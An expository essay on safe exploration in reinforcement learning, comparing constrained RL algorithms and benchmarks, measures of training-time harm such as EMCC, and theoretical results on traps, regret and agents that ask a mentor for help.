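| Algorithm | Return of final policy | Violation by final policy | Cost rate in training |
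|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

"Violation" means a method's cost above the limit as a fraction of PPO's cost above the limit. If PPO's final policy costs 125 per episode in some environment where the limit is 25, a score of 0.018 means a cost of about 26.8, so the Lagrangian methods came close to the limit.

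The cost rates don't show whether a run stayed within its allowance. If one in ten of PPO's steps was unsafe, the Lagrangian run's score of 0.265 would mean a rate of 0.0265, slightly above the accepted 0.025. If more than one in ten was unsafe, the Lagrangian run exceeded its allowance by more.

The agents gave up a lot of reward for this safety. TRPO-Lagrangian earned about a third of PPO's return overall, and only 15% in the more cluttered environments. With Doggo it earned about 5%, and PPO-Lagrangian earned practically nothing, although PPO without constraints had learned to walk and do the tasks. A robot that barely moves easily stays within a limit. With the simple Point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 57% of PPO's return.

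CPO earned more than twice as much as TRPO-Lagrangian but regularly exceeded the limit. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the constraint below any agent that satisfies it, so they rank CPO lower despite its higher return. They attributed its violations to approximation errors and noted that their results contradicted earlier ones. They also warned that they had tuned each algorithm by hand and might have missed better settings.

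CPO's poor results were partly due to the implementation. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) kept the limit of 25 in a successor benchmark, *Safety-Gymnasium*, and compared several implementations of the same algorithms. On four navigation tasks, OpenAI's version of CPO ended with costs between 2 and 3.7 times the limit. Their own version still exceeded the limit on all four tasks, with costs between 1.1 and 1.8 times the limit, and it earned less reward than OpenAI's.

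Ji and colleagues also found that Lagrangian methods swing above and below the limit, like the delivery car. During training, PPO-Lagrangian was far above or far below the limit more often than CPO was. Adjusting the penalty weight with a PID controller, a standard engineering device that also accounts for the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing, made the agent go far above the limit less often. The average reward stayed similar.

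### Injuries that must never happen, and a limit of 25

Ray and colleagues begin by saying that some errors are unacceptable, and that robots working with people "should never cause injury to the humans while exploring". Their experiments then allow as many as 2.5 million unsafe steps in a single run. The experiments would contradict that opening statement if a cost of 1 stood for an injured person.

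The best defence is that constrained RL does not require one limit for everything. The general formula allows several cost functions, each with its own limit. For the robot arm, a designer could write

contacts with a person: J₁(π) ≤ 0

contacts with the table: J₂(π) ≤ 25

and add a third limit for strain on the joints. The arm could then never make up for hitting a worker by being gentle with the table. Ray and colleagues combined all the costs into one for their experiments, although Safety Gym also reports them separately.

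A unit of cost also doesn't have to represent an injury. An agent can incur cost by driving into a hazard, a marked area of the floor, but this hurts nobody if the designer has drawn the area wide enough. A limit of 25 steps inside the area can therefore be compatible with a ban on injuries. This defence is weaker for vases and gremlins, where the agent incurs cost for actual contact.

The limit is also nonzero for a practical reason. Ray and colleagues say that standard RL methods without a model of the environment or a memory of past experience have to keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. With a limit of zero, all five algorithms would probably have failed, and the benchmark could not have ranked them.

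These points are a good defence of constrained RL in general, but they also limit what the results can show. If an algorithm learns to settle near 25 unsafe steps per episode, that doesn't show it can stay at zero. Anyone who wants to use it near people needs separate evidence that it can.

### Guarantees that hold in every episode

Many algorithms for constrained RL respect the limit only once training has converged, as Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out. They and others now require more:

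J_c(πₙ) ≤ d for every training episode n

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) proves such a guarantee for an agent that starts with at least one policy known to be safe, perhaps from a simulator. The agent learns a model of how the machine behaves and tracks the model's uncertainty. It estimates each possible policy's cost under the least favourable behaviour that still fits the data, and considers only policies whose estimated cost is at most d. Among these, it picks the one it expects to learn most about the machine from. As the uncertainty shrinks, more policies qualify. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent stops exploring for information and pursues reward.

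The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit d in every episode. It assumes that the machine responds smoothly to changes in its controls, that random disturbances follow a bell curve, and that the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. The actual cost of a single episode can still exceed d, because the guarantee covers only the average.

As and colleagues used very different limits in their experiments. For a simulated pendulum, the cost was the amount by which it exceeded a set speed, and the limit d was 0. The agent incurred no cost in ten episodes. For a cart balancing a pole, the cost was the distance by which the cart left its permitted range, and d was 0.75. The limit was 25 in Safety Gym and 100 in a harder cart task, both with episodes of 1,000 steps.

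The Safety Gym agents used camera images and had to learn the task from scratch, so As and colleagues allowed a warm-up of 200,000 steps, 4% of the training run, in which the agents did not have to be safe. They suggest that in the real world the warm-up could be supervised. Afterwards the agents broke the constraint much less often than those trained with competing methods. But a run that kept exactly to the limit for the remaining 4.8 million steps could still contain 120,000 unsafe steps.

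Wendl and colleagues' algorithm instead checks the cumulative cost before each action. It adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost that would follow if the agent took the action and then handed control to a cautious backup policy. If the total reaches d, the backup policy takes over immediately. Suppose d is 25 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 12, ignoring discounting, which gives later costs less weight. The agent may try a shortcut if the estimate for the rest of the episode is 10, for a total of 22, but not if the estimate is 14, for a total of 26. It can therefore visit places that the backup policy would avoid, as long as the estimated total stays below d.

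Vignola and colleagues sample possible versions of the machine's behaviour from their model and require the policy to respect the limit in all of them. With enough samples, at least one version is probably close to the machine's real behaviour. A formal guarantee can require a very large number of samples, but they found that far fewer were enough in practice. Both groups also tested their methods on real robots.

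All three guarantees hold throughout training, but they are of little use when d is zero. Vignola and colleagues assume that the agent starts with a policy whose cost is below d by a positive margin. A policy's cost cannot be negative, so their proof does not apply at d = 0. Wendl and colleagues' agent may explore only while its running total is below d. At d = 0 it never is, so the backup policy always stays in control. In As and colleagues' proof, a new policy qualifies only if the estimated cost of a known safe policy, plus an allowance for how differently the new one acts, is at most d. When d is zero, the allowance must also be zero, so the agent can never try anything new. Their agent did learn the pendulum task with a limit of zero, but it used a simplified version of the method that the proof does not fully cover.

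A designer who wants both zero injuries and one of these guarantees therefore has to constrain something less serious than injury. For instance, she could use the guarantee to limit how often the arm comes within half a metre of a worker. She would then need a separate argument that the arm won't hit the worker when it comes that close.

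## The view that safety is a matter of degree

In constrained RL, a designer still has to sort events into those that count as unsafe and those that don't. Aray, who had worked on Safety Gym, tentatively predicted in a comment on Hubinger's 2020 post that outcomes would range smoothly from those people want to those they don't, with a great deal in between and no sharp boundary around "accident".

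Aray's example is a robot arm that crashes into a table or wears out its joints. Roboticists often call the crash an accident. They don't call the wear an accident, but the arm's owner would still like to prevent it.

Aray also said that an important goal of safe exploration is for agents to learn such qualities from as little experience as possible. Aray joked that agents trained with current methods learn not to run into a wall by running into one millions of times.

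Someone could accept that harm comes in degrees without accepting that a robot should learn about harm from as few mistakes as possible, or the reverse. A gripper that handles glass may either break a glass or leave it intact, with nothing in between, but its owner would still want it to learn from two broken glasses rather than two thousand. Conversely, a manufacturer may already know exactly how much each movement wears a robot arm's joints. Harm then comes in degrees, but the arm doesn't have to learn about it by trial and error, because the engineers can include the wear in its training from the start.

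### Collisions and wear on one scale

Suppose a robot arm hits the table 10 times during training, and each collision costs 200 to repair. The arm also makes 60,000 rough motions, each causing 0.05 worth of wear on its joints.

collisions: 10 × 200 = 2,000

rough motions: 60,000 × 0.05 = 3,000

Counting only the 10 accidents leaves out the larger loss, from wear, and can lead engineers to pick the worse algorithm. Suppose a new version brakes hard whenever the arm gets near the table. This cuts collisions from 10 to 5 but adds 30,000 rough motions. Collisions now cost 1,000 and wear costs 4,500, so the total cost rises from 5,000 to 5,500.

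Counting more events as unsafe doesn't help much. If a rough motion counts as 1, the same as a collision, the original run scores 60,010. Preventing every collision would then lower the score by less than 0.02%, although it would cut the financial cost by 40%.

A graded cost avoids both mistakes, but someone has to set the prices. The price of a collision can be taken from the repair bill. The price of a rough motion is much harder to estimate, because the wear only becomes visible after thousands of them, and any error in the price is multiplied by 60,000. If the true figure were 0.03 instead of 0.05, wear would cost 1,800, and the collisions would be the larger loss.

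### Long violations and brief ones

At these prices, one collision counts the same as 4,000 rough motions. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object that total cost treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. The objection has little force if the only concern is the repair bill, because money adds up. But harm to people often doesn't add up in this way. A worker might not notice 4,000 light taps on the sleeve over a year, but would notice one blow with the same total force.

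Eckel and colleagues propose to judge severity by how long a violation lasts. Their measure is the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. For each episode, they find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode. An algorithm collects its episodes in batches, and from each batch they keep only the worst value:

MCC of a batch = the largest value of (longest unsafe run ÷ episode length) in that batch

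EMCC = average MCC over the batches

Suppose two arms each touch the table during 10 steps of a 50-step episode, so their total costs are identical. One leans on it for 10 steps in a row and scores 10/50 = 0.2, while the other taps it 10 separate times and scores 1/50 = 0.02.

The researchers calculate EMCC separately for each third of training so that safe behaviour near the end doesn't obscure dangerous behaviour at the start. They can also average only the highest values in each third to focus on the riskiest behaviour.

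Proponents of this view argue that brief violations are both less harmful and more useful than long ones. An agent that keeps crossing the edge of a forbidden area learns where the edge is, while one that wanders around inside the area learns little it can use.

To test the measure, they built a simple task, Circle2D. The agent gets more reward the closer it is to the centre of a circle, but most of the circle is forbidden, and each step in the forbidden area adds 1 to the cost. The best permitted spot lies at the end of a corridor on the far side. Episodes last at most 50 steps, and the limit on average cost is 5. The table gives results for the hardest version, averaged over three runs. WCSAC constrains cost in the worst episodes rather than the average cost, and SAC-LB replaces the Lagrangian method's adjustable penalty weight with a penalty that rises steeply near the limit.

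| Algorithm | Cost rate in training | EMCC in the last third | Cost of the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.11 | 0.20 | 8.28 |
| WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| SAC-LB | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.21 | 0.19 | 9.00 |

CPO, WCSAC and SAC-LB have the same cost rate, so that measure alone can't show which of them trained more safely. In the episodes that EMCC picks out, WCSAC's longest violation lasted about half the episode and CPO's about a fifth. Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely.

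If anything, the comparison puts CPO at a disadvantage, because CPO collected 10 episodes per batch and its score reflects the worst of the 10, while WCSAC collected one episode at a time. Differences in batch size also make some of the other results harder to interpret. In a task from Ji and colleagues' benchmark where a robot circles inside a boundary, TRPO-Lagrangian had an EMCC of 0.58 in the last third of training, against 0.21 for SAC-Lagrangian, even though SAC-Lagrangian had almost twice the cost rate. Batch size may explain part of the gap, since TRPO-Lagrangian's batches held 20 episodes and SAC-Lagrangian's held one.

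A bad policy can also have a low EMCC. TRPO-Lagrangian has the lowest score in the table because it ignored the forbidden area and took a short route straight through it. Its final policy spent 9 steps inside in each episode, and 9/50 is 0.18, close to its score of 0.19. The researchers acknowledge the problem and recommend reading EMCC together with the average cost. CPO's final policy also broke the limit, while WCSAC and SAC-LB, which had much longer violations in training, ended with almost no cost.

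A more serious problem for the view that safety is a matter of degree is that EMCC measures how long a violation lasts, not how bad it is. In Circle2D, every unsafe step has a cost of 1. If the arm smashes into the table and bounces off within a single step, the collision gets the lowest score a violation can have. A series of 20 rough motions would score 20 times as high, although by the damage values above it does 1 unit of damage and the collision does 200. EMCC corrects one weakness of total cost, but measuring severity still requires a graded cost.

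### Binary and graded costs in later benchmarks

In the documentation for their benchmark, Safety-Gymnasium, Ji and colleagues criticise Safety Gym's binary costs. They quote the line of code that turns any positive cost into 1, and argue that a robot should incur a higher cost for knocking a vase away at high speed than for nudging it.

Yet they kept binary costs for several of their own tasks. A robot that exceeds the speed limit incurs a cost of 1 per step, however fast it is going. In a task with a robotic hand, one finger joint can turn up to 20 degrees either way but should stay within 10, and the cost is the same at 11 degrees as at 20.

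In *CRAX*, a benchmark published in June 2026, the designers mixed the two kinds. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, use binary costs when a robot hits a solid obstacle, leaves the permitted area or puts down a leg it should hold up. They use graded costs for other hazards. A crouching humanoid incurs more cost the higher it rises above an imaginary ceiling. A two-legged walker has to avoid marked zones on the ground, and each step into a zone costs

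cost ∝ (1 − distance from the centre ÷ radius of the zone)²

In one task, the cost of stepping into a hazard grows with the square of the depth. Before a constant scales both, a foot a tenth of the way in has a cost of 0.01 and a foot halfway in has a cost of 0.25, which is 25 times as much. In another task, the designers didn't square the depth for round hazards, so the same two positions differ by a factor of 5. The hazards in both tasks are imaginary, so nothing about them explains why depth should matter so much more in one task than in the other. A designer who replaces a binary cost with a graded one has to choose the shape of the curve as well as where it starts.

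*CRAX* offers both binary and graded costs for exceeding a speed limit. In the easiest humanoid task, the limit is 1.41 metres per second. Under the default binary cost, running at 1.51 metres per second incurs the same cost as running at 2.41. Under the graded option, the faster speed incurs ten times the cost because it exceeds the limit by ten times as much.

Whether costs are graded or binary matters less if the limit is zero, because both then rule out the same policies. In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) set that limit for every safe algorithm they benchmarked. Their robots incur a cost for entering dangerous areas, including "ghosts" that move towards them. CPO and the Lagrangian methods reduced costs but had difficulty reaching zero. When an agent misses that target, the size of each violation matters again, because engineers need to distinguish minor violations from serious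 ones.

Aray's example of wear also has a close relative in *CRAX*. In two tasks, Tomilin and colleagues penalise the effort that the robot's motors make. For the crouching humanoid, the reward at each step is

reward = forward speed + 1 − 0.01 × (size of the motor commands)²

The task with raised legs has a similar penalty, with 0.5 instead of 0.01. Both penalties reduce the reward without adding to the cost. Heavy motor use therefore counts as poor performance rather than a safety violation, and a robot could strain its motors at every step and still satisfy the safety limit.

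### Do fast learners do less harm?

Aray thought that, for the moment, anything that helps an agent learn from less experience probably also makes its exploration safer. For example, if a robot arm hits the table in 1 of every 100 episodes while learning a task, an algorithm that needs 1,000 episodes will cause about 10 collisions, and one that needs 10,000 will cause about 100.

Tomilin and colleagues measured both speed and harm for four constrained algorithms on the easiest version of each of their eight tasks. They trained each algorithm ten times on every task, for 500 million steps each time. Their measure of speed is the average reward over the whole of training, divided by the best final reward that any of the constrained methods reached. An agent that performs well from early on scores close to 1. Their measure of harm is

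violation = average over training of max(cost per episode − 25, 0) ÷ 25

so a score of 0.5 means that the agent exceeded the limit by 12.5 units per episode on average.

P3O, which raises its penalty on cost when the agent breaks the limit, learned fastest, with an average speed of 0.59. It learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five tasks, but it also broke the limit most, except in a task where a robot circles inside a boundary. On the humanoid speed task, it exceeded the limit by more than 25 units per episode on average, which was more than double the allowed cost. It satisfied the limit by the end of training, so anyone who looked only at the final policy would have missed the harm.

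The ordinary Lagrangian method and the version with a PID controller learned at similar speeds (0.51 and 0.48), but the PID version broke the limit less on every task where either did. Some of the harm in training therefore comes from how the algorithm adjusts its penalty, not from how quickly the agent learns the task.

A method can look safe only because it learns slowly. On the humanoid speed task, a fourth method, FOCOPS, was the only one that never exceeded the limit, but it barely learned to run.

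These results count against a general link between fast learning and safe learning, but not decisively. The researchers measured how fast agents learned to earn reward, while Aray was mainly concerned with how fast they learn to avoid harm. They also did not test methods that learn a model of the environment, which might need much less experience. And their measure does not count any cost below the limit. Suppose one agent has a cost of 75 per episode for the first tenth of training and 20 afterwards, while another stays at 25. Their average costs are almost the same, 25.5 and 25, but the first has a violation score of 0.2 and the second has a score of 0. On Aray's view, the 25 units that the second agent incurs in every episode are also harm.

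*CRAX* lets agents gather experience faster but doesn't reduce how much they need. It runs on graphics chips, at 25 to 180 times the top speed that Safety-Gymnasium reached on the same hardware. On a task with a simple robot arm, 500 million steps took 13 minutes. This is a great help to researchers comparing algorithms, because simulated collisions do no physical damage, but a factory can't speed up a real arm in the same way.

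### Memory of past mistakes

The algorithms that Ray and colleagues tested had to keep encountering unsafe events partly because they did not store past experience. Some other algorithms store their experience and train on it repeatedly, so they might need fewer collisions.

Eckel and colleagues' results don't support that expectation. On three tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, they compared two algorithms without such a memory (CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian) with three that could store up to 500,000 steps. On every task, all three algorithms with a memory had higher cost rates than both of those without. The gap was widest for a one-legged robot with a speed limit, where SAC-Lagrangian and SAC-LB had cost rates of 0.72 and 0.73, against 0.17 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.12 for CPO. With only three runs per task, the small differences mean little, but this one is large. The two SAC algorithms also earned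 the most reward on that task, so they had apparently learned to hop fast much better than they had learned to stay within the limit.

Memory doesn't always have that effect. When Tomilin and colleagues trained SAC-Lagrangian on four of their own tasks, reusing each stored step about 16 times, the final policy stayed within the cost limit of 25 on all four, with costs of only 5.4 and 0.4 on two of them. These figures don't include the harm done during training.

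More direct support for Aray comes from *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025), which trains a second network to estimate how far the agent is from an unsafe state. After each episode, the system labels each state the agent passed through with the number of steps that remained before something unsafe happened. If nothing unsafe happened, the label is the longest distance the network considers. From these labels, the network learns to predict, for any state, the probability that an unsafe state is one step away, two steps away and so on. The agent receives this prediction along with its usual observations.

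In this way, the agent gets a graded warning from a signal that records only whether it failed. A robot that has fallen into the water ten times has only ten failures to learn from, but it can use every step that led up to them to learn how close it was to falling.

The researchers tried the method on a robotic hand that turns a pen, a simulated car in traffic, and two Safety Gym tasks. The standard methods did badly on the first two. CPO dropped the pen about 6,700 times, and in the driving task it accumulated a cost of about 2,700 while succeeding in fewer than one attempt in ten. Mani and colleagues report that agents with the added prediction learned from less experience and broke fewer constraints in training. The network started with no prior knowledge, so the improvement did not depend on engineers describing the dangers in advance. Aray hoped for this combination of faster learning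 and fewer violations, although here it came from learning about safety in particular and not just from learning faster.

### When lessons about danger get in the way

Aray also expected that engineers might at some point have to make agents learn other things more slowly so that they learn about safety faster. A similar tradeoff already occurs when an agent draws too strong a conclusion from its first accidents.

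Mani and colleagues demonstrate the problem on Leike and colleagues' island. They used four versions of it, so that the robot couldn't just memorise a route, and penalised the robot for each fall into the water. A standard agent called DQN soon learned to avoid the water by stepping back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the episode ran out. Its early penalties had made every part of the island look dangerous, so it stopped exploring and never found out which parts were safe.

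Measured by its number of falls, this agent had learned about safety very quickly, but it had also become useless. When the researchers told it how far it was from the nearest water, it explored much more of the island and learned to reach the goal. The problem was therefore that the agent had been equally cautious in places with very different risks.

The opposite approach is to learn the task first and add safety later. On the hardest versions of their tasks, Tomilin and colleagues trained agents without any constraint for half of the available steps, then switched to a constrained algorithm. This helped the two-legged walker, because agents trained with the constraint from the start had become too cautious. For the robot arm, agents trained with three of the four constrained methods still exceeded the limit at the end, because they had picked up habits that later training did not remove.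 The unconstrained training would also have been dangerous outside a simulator.

Some safety methods need a period of dangerous training before they can work. Zhao and colleagues tested a version of the safety layer proposed by Dalal and colleagues, which replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. The layer has to estimate how unsafe each action is, so the researchers collected data by letting the robot train without constraints for the first third of the run. Afterwards the layer worked well for a drone and a simple arm. On a four-legged robot, whose movements are harder to predict, unsafe behavior increased significantly, so the unprotected training brought little benefit.

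### Thresholds on a continuous scale

Limits can be useful even if harm comes in degrees. The Health and Safety Executive, the UK's workplace safety regulator, treats risk as a continuous scale and divides it into three bands. Employers may not run risks in the top band, called unacceptable, except in extraordinary circumstances. They may run risks in the middle band, called tolerable, only after reducing them as far as is reasonably practicable. Risks in the bottom band, called broadly acceptable, usually need no further action. As a guideline, the regulator puts the upper boundary for workers at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year and the lower boundary at 1 in a million.

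A robot arm that exposes each worker to a 1 in 50,000 chance of death per year would fall in the middle band. The factory could use it, but would have to fit a better guard unless the cost was grossly out of proportion to the risk the guard would remove. People can accept 1 in 1,000 as a limit without believing that anything special happens at exactly that point, just as they can accept a speed limit without believing that driving suddenly becomes dangerous at one kilometre per hour above it.

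The bands are therefore compatible with Aray's prediction. They also combine features of the other views. The upper boundary works like a constraint, but the employer has to keep reducing harm below it, whereas an algorithm with a single limit does not reduce harm further once it meets that limit.

Each further cut to the limit usually reduces reward by more than the last, so the middle band needs a test of proportion. Tomilin and colleagues trained a Lagrangian agent with limits of 15, 25 and 35. The agent lost much more reward when they tightened the limit from 25 to 15 than it gained when they loosened it from 25 to 35.

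But the regulator's bands classify risks rather than outcomes, so a machine that could deal a worker a terrible blow to the head may still be broadly acceptable if the chance is small enough. Someone who holds that certain accidents must never happen would want the outcome alone to determine whether the machine is acceptable. The regulator's approach does not fully meet that demand, although no real factory can reduce the probability of an accident to exactly zero.

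Varshney and Alemzadeh (2017), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, define safety in terms of reducing both risk and uncertainty about harmful events, and they count an unwanted outcome as harmful only if its severity passes a threshold. On this definition, a wrong medical diagnosis is a safety problem, but an unwanted film recommendation is only a nuisance. A collision with a worker would also be a safety problem, while 0.05 worth of joint wear would presumably be left to maintenance.

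That agrees with the way most people use the word, but wear is an awkward case. Suppose each rough motion adds a one-in-a-million chance that a joint will fail suddenly and drop a heavy part. After 60,000 rough motions, the chance of a failure is about 6%, which is a serious risk of the sort of event that Varshney and Alemzadeh would count. A designer who applies the threshold to single motions would ignore this risk. To avoid that, the designer would have to apply the threshold to what the motions can lead to, and so keep track of wear, as Aray wanted.

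### Telling safety apart from performance

If every unwanted outcome has a numerical penalty, the designer can subtract the penalties from the reward and use an ordinary RL algorithm. It is then hard to see what makes safety a separate subject. Aray's range runs from things people want to things they don't, so it also covers an arm that merely works slowly.

Suppose one algorithm earns 20,000 from the parts it places during training and does 5,000 in damage, while another earns 16,000 and does 1,500 in damage. The first comes out ahead, by 15,000 to 14,500, but does more than three times as much damage. Most people would call it more profitable and less safe. If safety just meant a good total, it would be the safer algorithm. The commenter who would replace the whole target with low regret might accept this, since the first algorithm leaves its owner better off.

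To say that, they need to separate damage from missed gains. One way is to ask whether the owner is worse off than if the arm had never been switched on. Collisions and wear do leave the owner worse off, while slow work only reduces the profit. This test counts wear as damage, along with collisions, as Aray would like, and excludes slowness. But it also counts the electricity bill as damage, since the owner would have saved that power by leaving the arm off, and hardly anyone would call that a safety problem.

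It may be more useful to distinguish losses by who bears them. The owner pays for power, joints and most damage to the table, and also receives the income from the parts, so she can decide how much wear a faster arm is worth. A worker who gets hit has not agreed to any such trade, and a price that the owner considers fair gives him little protection. A designer can set a separate limit on the worker's injuries, as constrained RL permits, and use prices only for losses that fall on the owner. Harm to property and machinery would then be a matter of degree, but extra income could not justify exceeding the limit on injuries.

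## Harm that cannot be undone as the dividing line

A commenter on Hubinger's 2020 post proposed judging a learner by its total regret over all its episodes, without a separate concept of an accident. A catastrophe would be an outcome bad enough to make up most of that regret. Where such outcomes are possible, a low-regret learner has to be safe, though it must still gather some information for later episodes. Safe exploration would then have the same goal as learning in general.

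Suppose a robot arm has 1,000 episodes in which to learn. A quick method loses 6 parts per episode and hits a worker once in the 1,000 episodes, while a careful method loses 20 parts per episode and hits nobody. If the designer counts the blow as equal to losing 100,000 parts, the quick method has a regret of 106,000 and the careful one 20,000, so minimizing regret favors the careful method without a definition of an accident. If the blow counts as only 10,000 parts, the quick method has the lower regret, at 16,000 compared with 20,000.

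The proposal therefore needs to set the right penalties for harm. Even then, no learner can guarantee low regret if some mistakes are permanent and it cannot tell in advance which ones.

### Two doors

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proves this with an example that works equally well with doors. An agent stands in front of two identical doors. Behind one is a room that pays 1 per step for ever. Behind the other is a trap that pays 0 for ever. The agent opens the left door with probability p and then has T steps to live with the result:

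expected regret if the left door is the good one = (1 − p) × T

expected regret if the right door is the good one = p × T

The agent's regrets in the two worlds add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. An agent that always goes left has no regret in one world and a regret of T in the other. Tossing a coin gives T/2 in both. Theorists usually want a learner to have *sublinear* regret, meaning that its average regret per step shrinks towards zero as T grows. Here the average stays at a half or more in at least one world, however large T is.

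If the agent can walk back out, a wrong choice earns it 0 for only one step before it turns round and takes the other door. Its regret is about 1, however large T is. The first step behind the wrong door is equally bad in both versions, and the trap never damages anything, so all the extra loss comes from having to stay.

Most theorists avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, or that a reset follows each episode. Kosoy points out that some researchers instead compare the agent in each episode with the best policy *from its current position*. By that measure, an agent in the trap soon has no regret, because no policy could do better from there. Kosoy adds that algorithms with low regret by this measure in a wide enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. The commenter's proposal therefore only works if researchers count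 regret from the start of learning and don't assume resets that the real world lacks.

### An agent that keeps trying everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a more general result about learners that explore thoroughly. They consider agents that will eventually act optimally in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are no resets, and each reward lies between 0 and 1. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in all these environments,

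V*(history so far) − V^π(history so far) → 0 with probability 1

Here V^π is the future reward the agent can expect under its policy, with later rewards counting for less, and V* is the highest such value any policy could achieve from the same point. Both are scaled so that 1 means the highest possible reward at every step. This standard is as forgiving as the one Kosoy criticises, because an agent in a trap is compared only with policies that start in the same trap, and so meets it.

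The theorem also assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal rewards for ever, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. They prove that for any event, with probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, there is never again a recognisable opportunity to bring it about with even a small fixed probability.

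The proof relies on such an agent having to try everything infinitely often. While its rewards are below the maximum, it cannot rule out that some neglected behaviour would now earn more, and it must do well in the worlds where that is true. Suppose one of these behaviours has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time it is tried. The chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000, and it keeps falling with further attempts.

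So either the agent is eventually destroyed or it loses every opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They compare it to a mental hospital, where a patient could use even a pen for self-harm, so removing every means of self-harm also removes much ordinary freedom. They would not call a chess program incapacitated merely because it can't destroy itself. The theorem also covers harm to others, such as a worker's death, if the event appears in the agent's observations.

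The result sets no time limit, so it doesn't imply that a robot will wreck itself within its working life. It also applies only to an agent that rules out no computable environment in advance, so it doesn't cover one designed with the knowledge that water is fatal. The theorem does rule out safety through thorough exploration alone. The forum post *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, which discusses the paper, advises, "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it," and recommends that a person or some other trusted party explore instead.

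### Asking someone who knows

If a guide knows which door is good, the agent can ask once, watch the guide open it, and go in with no regret. In a larger world, the agent has difficulty knowing when to ask. In the work by Saunders and colleagues, overseers watched Atari agents continuously for hours, whereas the agents in this line of research decide when they need help, and should need it less often over time.

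Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, leaves its exploration to a mentor. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn a lot from doing so. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. In a simple test environment with traps and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

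Kosoy gives explicit rates for a setting where, at each step, the agent either acts or delegates the action to an advisor, and it sees what the advisor does. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the world and the advisor behave. One of them is true, and each describes a world with finitely many states and actions. The advice can be poor, as long as the advisor never steps into a trap and takes the best action with at least some small probability.

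The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks the hypotheses it has not yet discarded. If the advisor would never take that action under one of them, the action might lead into a trap, so the agent delegates to the advisor. In front of the two doors it delegates once, because each door is a trap under one of the hypotheses. The advisor's choice then shows which hypothesis is true.

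Kosoy measures the agent's horizon by its discount factor γ, the share of its weight that a reward keeps with each step of delay. If H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter, then

regret: of order H^(3/4)

delegations: of order H^(1/4)

With a horizon of a million steps, that is about 32,000 units of regret and 32 delegations, ignoring constant factors. But those factors are large, and one of them grows slightly faster than the number of hypotheses to the power of 1.5. For 100 hypotheses, even with every other factor set to 1, the regret bound guarantees nothing until the horizon exceeds 4.6 trillion steps. The algorithm may do much better than its worst-case bound, but the proof is far from practical use.

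A finite list of states is also a problem, because a real machine never meets exactly the same situation twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, allow infinitely many situations. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, and for them the payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding one. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of getting through the whole run:

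regret = (mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout) − (agent's chance)

A mentor who is 99.999% safe at each step has a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has a 37% chance, so its regret, the difference between the two probabilities, is 0.62.

Plaut and colleagues object that sublinear regret, the usual target, is too weak here. A learner that causes 1,000 catastrophes in a million steps and 10,000 in a hundred million would meet it, because the average per step falls towards zero. They require the *total* extra chance of catastrophe to approach zero. Their objection also applies to the commenter's proposal in its usual mathematical form. If a fatal blow to a worker carries a penalty of a million and happens exactly once, the regret from it is sublinear, because the average penalty per step approaches zero as the number of steps grows.

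Their first result is that, in the worst case, any agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even with a perfectly safe mentor. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own correct action. If there are many more regions than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries only a slight risk, but over the whole run these risks make a catastrophe nearly certain.

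Two further conditions are enough to guarantee safety. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class simple enough for a standard algorithm to learn when no mistake is fatal, and an action the mentor takes in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent runs a standard learning algorithm that weighs the candidate policies, and it asks for help whenever the mentor hasn't taken the proposed action in a sufficiently similar situation. The algorithm keeps the number of mistakes low, and asking for help limits the harm from each one.

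The bounds depend on n, the number of measurements that describe a situation. For two possible actions, ignoring constants and logarithms,

regret: T^(−1/(2n+1))

questions: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

With one measurement and a million steps, the agent's chance of catastrophe is about 1 percentage point higher than the mentor's, and the agent asks about 100,000 questions. With ten measurements, the gap is about 52 percentage points and the agent asks about 720,000 questions. A robot with ten sensors would ask for help on 72% of its steps and still be much less safe than its mentor. The gap and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both shrink as the number of steps grows, but very slowly.

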